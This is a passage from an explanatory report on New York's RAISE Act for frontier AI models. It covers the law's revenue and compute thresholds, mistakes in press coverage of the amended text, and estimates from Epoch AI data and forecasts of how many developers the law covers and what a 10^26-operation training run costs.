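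A related worry is that the original developer might have to answer for other people's changes. The newsletter article *More on SB 53* notes that California requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified version" of a model, and that the original developer may not know about someone else's modification. New York copied this wording but attaches the duty to the frontier developer that deploys the modified version, so a company that only published the original weights should not have to report on someone else's version.

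The law is less clear about incident reports. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, Hochul wrote that a developer reporting on a model modified by an unaffiliated third party could describe the limits of its knowledge. She evidently thought original developers might file such reports. The final text has no such provision.

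### Reports that mixed the two versions

Several accounts of the December 2025 signing mixed the 2025 text with the agreed replacement. Loring (2026), in *New York's RAISE Act*, tried to describe the agreed version on January 2, four days before legislators introduced it. He combined the new $500 million revenue test with the old $100 million cost test and the distillation clause. Under that combination, A would be the only one of the five companies with duties. Loring also warned that high-revenue companies could be covered for distilling a frontier model, but the amended law doesn't cover companies on that basis.

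Davis Wright Tremaine's article on the signing combined the 2025 text's $100 million threshold with the new fines of $1 million and $3 million. The firm later added a note about the coming changes.

Some errors about the law persisted after the confusion over the signing had cleared up. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), published a week after Hochul signed the amendment, says the amendment added the computing threshold, but the 2025 text already included the threshold of 10^26 operations. The Future of Privacy Forum described the old $100 million test as a measure of annual spending, but it measured cumulative spending.

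The most common error is leaving out the light tier. PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026) reported in January that the law would bind developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) gave the same description in November. Transformer made the same mistake about SB 53 in October 2025 and corrected it. A startup like E that relied on such a summary would think it had no duties, but it would have to publish a transparency report with its next frontier model.

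## How many companies pass the thresholds, now and later

When New York opened its register in November 2026, the state's announcement named no companies, and neither does the law, as Bot Mutiny noted. Chip Dispatch listed OpenAI and Anthropic among the developers that must register. That is almost certainly right, but it doesn't mean that either had registered. Section 1428, on the New York State Senate's website, requires the new office to publish a list of the companies that file, without their contact details, starting when the rest of the law takes effect.

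Even a complete list will leave out the companies in the light tier. The filings could help the office decide whose revenue to add together. A privately held developer must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the previous five years. For a publicly traded company, the threshold is 50%.

### The training runs that outsiders know about

Until the list appears, the best evidence comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that estimates how much computing developers use. Its table of models trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of New York's threshold, runs to mid-2025 and has 33 entries. Only two, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6×10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5×10^26), have estimates above 10^26. In a September 2026 summary, Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5×10^26, which brings the total to three models from two companies.

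The true number is probably much higher, and the estimates are uncertain. Epoch calls its figure for Claude Opus 4 speculative and gives a probable range of 5×10^25 to 2×10^26, so the model may be under the 10^26 threshold. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, at 6.4×10^25, may be over it. When developers disclose too little, Epoch estimates the computing from a model's test scores. When it tested this method on models whose computing it already knew, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If the GPT-4.5 estimate is too low by that much, the model is above 10^26. Grok-3 would be above the threshold even if its estimate were three times too high. For OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the table has no figure, only a judgment that they passed 10^25.

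### Which companies are probably covered

Hardware gives a better idea of who could have passed the threshold since then. According to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), the five developers with the most computing capacity in 2025 and 2026 were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI. The largest known AI data center, which Amazon built for Anthropic, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At 4×10^14 useful operations per chip per second, it could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about four days. All five developers have very likely passed the threshold by now.

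All five have revenue far above $500 million, alone or with a parent company. As the table shows, it is uncertain whether all five pass the computing threshold.

| Company | Evidence of a run above 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million? | Likely duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | Estimates for Grok-3 and Grok 4 | Yes, with SpaceX | Full |
| Anthropic | Speculative estimate for Claude Opus 4; very large data center | Yes | Full |
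| OpenAI, Google, Meta | Computing capacity | Yes | Full |
| Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia, ByteDance | Access to enough hardware | Yes | Full, if they have passed 10^26 |
| Mistral, Zhipu | Earlier models at a fifth and a third of the threshold | Uncertain | Light or full, if they have passed 10^26 |
| Safe Superintelligence | Outsiders' belief that it does large runs | Probably not | Light, if it has passed 10^26 |

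On this evidence, between five and about ten companies will have the full duties when the law takes effect. The number with only the light duties is harder to estimate. A lab that hasn't released a model has no transparency report to publish and no register to join, so outsiders may not know it is covered.

Chinese developers count if their models are available in New York. The largest Chinese estimate in Epoch's table is 3.6×10^25, for Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus, followed by 2.5×10^25 for ByteDance's Doubao-pro. Epoch estimates that the computing used for leading language models grows roughly fivefold a year. A developer that started at Zhipu's level and kept up with that growth would pass 10^26 in about eight months, so some Chinese companies have probably passed it already. ByteDance would have the full duties, but Zhipu is much smaller and could be in either tier.

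The most uncertain cases are companies that fine-tune other developers' open models, such as Airbnb and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor. Airbnb has billions of dollars in revenue, and Anysphere said in November 2025 that its annualized revenue had passed $1 billion. Both could face the full duties if the original developer's computing counts toward their total, and so could any other big company that fine-tuned a large enough model. The answer to that legal question could change the number of covered companies more than any correction to Epoch's estimates.

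### What forecasters expected

Two forecasts from spring 2025 project how many models will pass 10^26 operations. Both draw on Epoch's database of notable models, which includes models that are, for example, highly cited, widely used or expensive to train.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, expected between 45 and 148 models trained with more than 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, with a median of 81. They assumed that the total computing available for AI would grow by a factor of about 4.1 each year, and assigned 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided this amount among large and small models in the proportions they had found for 2017 to 2023, and counted the models above the threshold.

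Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected the size of the largest training run from investment, chip performance and training time. It then used the historical spread of model sizes to estimate how many other models would come close to that size. Its median forecast was about 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. Its low and high scenarios for 2030 were 61 and 528. In the low scenario, spending levels off and only one or two developers stay at the top, but the count still reaches 61 because 10^26 is by then far below the largest runs.

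Epoch's published figures confirm only three of the ten models it expected by 2026. They also show no sign that the largest training run grew 4.6 times a year, as Epoch assumed. Starting from Grok-3 in February 2025, that rate would have produced a run of about 5×10^27 operations by September 2026, ten times the size of Grok 4. Developers may have used their new hardware for other things, such as experiments and serving customers. But they also disclose little about their training, so the other seven models could easily exist. Epoch AI's older *Tracking large scale AI models* was also slightly early, projecting that the top models would pass 10^26 in 2024 if growth continued at four times a year. Kumar and Manning's forecast still has two years to run.

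Neither forecast counts companies. The 33 models in Epoch's table came from 12 companies, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. If the same ratio held at 10^26, the 81 models in Kumar and Manning's median forecast would come from about 30 companies worldwide by the end of 2028, and their full range would give 16 to 54 companies. These estimates are probably too high, because the model count is a running total and the leading companies keep adding to it. Some of the companies may also never offer a model in New York.

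The history of the lower threshold suggests a nearer date. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* lists GPT-4 as the first model above 10^25, in March 2023, and Grok-3 as the first above 10^26, 23 months later. If other companies follow with the same delay, about a dozen will have passed 10^26 by the middle of 2027. Of the 12 companies above 10^25, all but Inflection, Mistral and Zhipu have billions of dollars in revenue, including their parent companies' revenue.

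In June 2025 Zvi Mowshowitz asked OpenAI's o3-pro, a language model, how many developers the bill would reach by 2029. Its guess was about six American companies training frontier models: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and perhaps Amazon, Apple or an open-source group. The guess also included about six more companies that would spend over $5 million on a distilled model, starting with Cohere and then maybe Databricks or Perplexity.

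The first five names match Epoch's 2026 list of the developers with the most computing power, but that was easy to predict because all five were already prominent in 2025. The guess about distillers no longer affects coverage because the amendment dropped the distillation clause.

### What a run of 10^26 operations costs

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. Chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so it is reasonable to assume they achieve 40% of that, or 4×10^14. At this rate, one chip would need 2.5×10^11 seconds, or about 69 million hours, to perform 10^26 operations. At $2 to $3 per chip-hour, the run would cost roughly $140 million to $210 million.

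The result depends heavily on the assumptions. An H100 works about twice as fast with less precise 8-bit numbers, which cuts the cost to between $70 million and $105 million. Newer chips are faster still, such as Google's TPUv7, which Epoch estimates performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations as an H100. Faster chips usually rent for more, so the table shows the hourly price at which a run of exactly 10^26 operations would cost $100 million, the dollar threshold in the 2025 text. It assumes 40% efficiency throughout.

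| Chip and number format | Chip-hours for 10^26 operations | Hourly price at which the run costs $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 69 million | $1.44 |
| H100, 8-bit | 35 million | $2.88 |
| TPUv7, 8-bit | 15 million | $6.62 |

Real training runs often mix formats, so their costs fall between the 16-bit and 8-bit figures. The invented companies A and B paid $75 million per 10^26 operations, which matches 8-bit training on H100s at a little over $2 an hour. Company E paid slightly less. If E had trained in 16-bit at $2 to $3 an hour, its run would have cost about $150 million to $230 million, and E would have been a large developer under the 2025 text.

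### Would cheaper training bring in startups?

The American Innovators Network expected cheaper training to bring more organizations under the law. Cheaper chips could do that, because they let a startup buy more operations with the same money. But if better methods let a startup build an equally capable model with fewer operations, it moves further from the threshold, which both texts base on operations rather than ability.

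Under the 2025 text, cheaper chips could have brought in only companies that already spent more than $100 million on a run. Suppose 10^26 operations cost $140 million and a developer spends $120 million on a run. It gets about 8.6×10^25 operations and has no duties. If prices halve, the same $120 million buys 1.7×10^26 operations, and the developer is covered. Once 10^26 operations cost less than $100 million, further price cuts bring in no new companies and can even take some out. If company B's $150 million run had cost half as much, B would not have been a large developer.

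After that point, only bigger budgets would widen the bill's coverage. Epoch found that spending on the largest models was growing by a factor of 2.4 each year. At that rate, a startup that spent $10 million on its largest run would reach $100 million in a little over two and a half years. Most startups can't increase their spending that fast, and one that did would be spending as much on computing as the companies the sponsors had in mind.

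Under the amended law, cheaper chips do bring in smaller companies, and Epoch's figures can be used to estimate how quickly. The computing used to train notable models was growing 4.4 times a year, while spending on the largest models grew 2.4 times, so a dollar bought about 1.8 times as many operations each year. This is approximate because the two growth rates cover different groups of models. If the trend continued, a run that costs $140 million today would cost about $24 million in three years, which a well-funded startup could afford. The network's argument is therefore stronger against the amended law than against the bill it opposed, although a startup that can build on an open model may have no reason to train its own.

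These newcomers would have only the light duties. Cheaper computing can't raise a startup's revenue above $500 million, but it could bring large companies from other industries under the full duties. A bank with $10 billion in revenue would have those duties as soon as it began training a general-purpose model meant to use more than 10^26 operations.

### Who can change the thresholds

Neither text adjusts its dollar figures for inflation. If prices rise 3% a year, the $500 million threshold will be worth about $370 million in today's money after ten years. That would slowly bring in smaller companies, but the fixed threshold for computing operations matters much more when the computing used for leading models grows about fivefold every year. Epoch warned in its 2025 forecast that regulators using a fixed threshold would have to handle many models or raise the threshold over time.

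New York's law doesn't require anyone to review the thresholds. From January 1, 2028, the office must send the governor and legislative leaders a yearly report that includes "recommended updates to this article, if any", according to the New York State Senate's text of the amendment. The office could use the report to propose a higher threshold, but the section on its rulemaking power doesn't let it change the numbers in the definitions, so changing them would take a new law.

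According to the law firm ZwillGen, California's law provides for a review of its definition of a large developer, partly to keep the definition in line with federal and international usage. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review tell companies to keep checking whether they are covered, because they expect California's definitions to expand.

Kumar and Manning also tested a moving threshold, which would cover every model whose training run was at least a tenth the size of the largest so far. Their median forecast was that this rule would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. New York would need a reliable figure for the largest run to use such a rule, and the amended law doesn't require developers to publish one.
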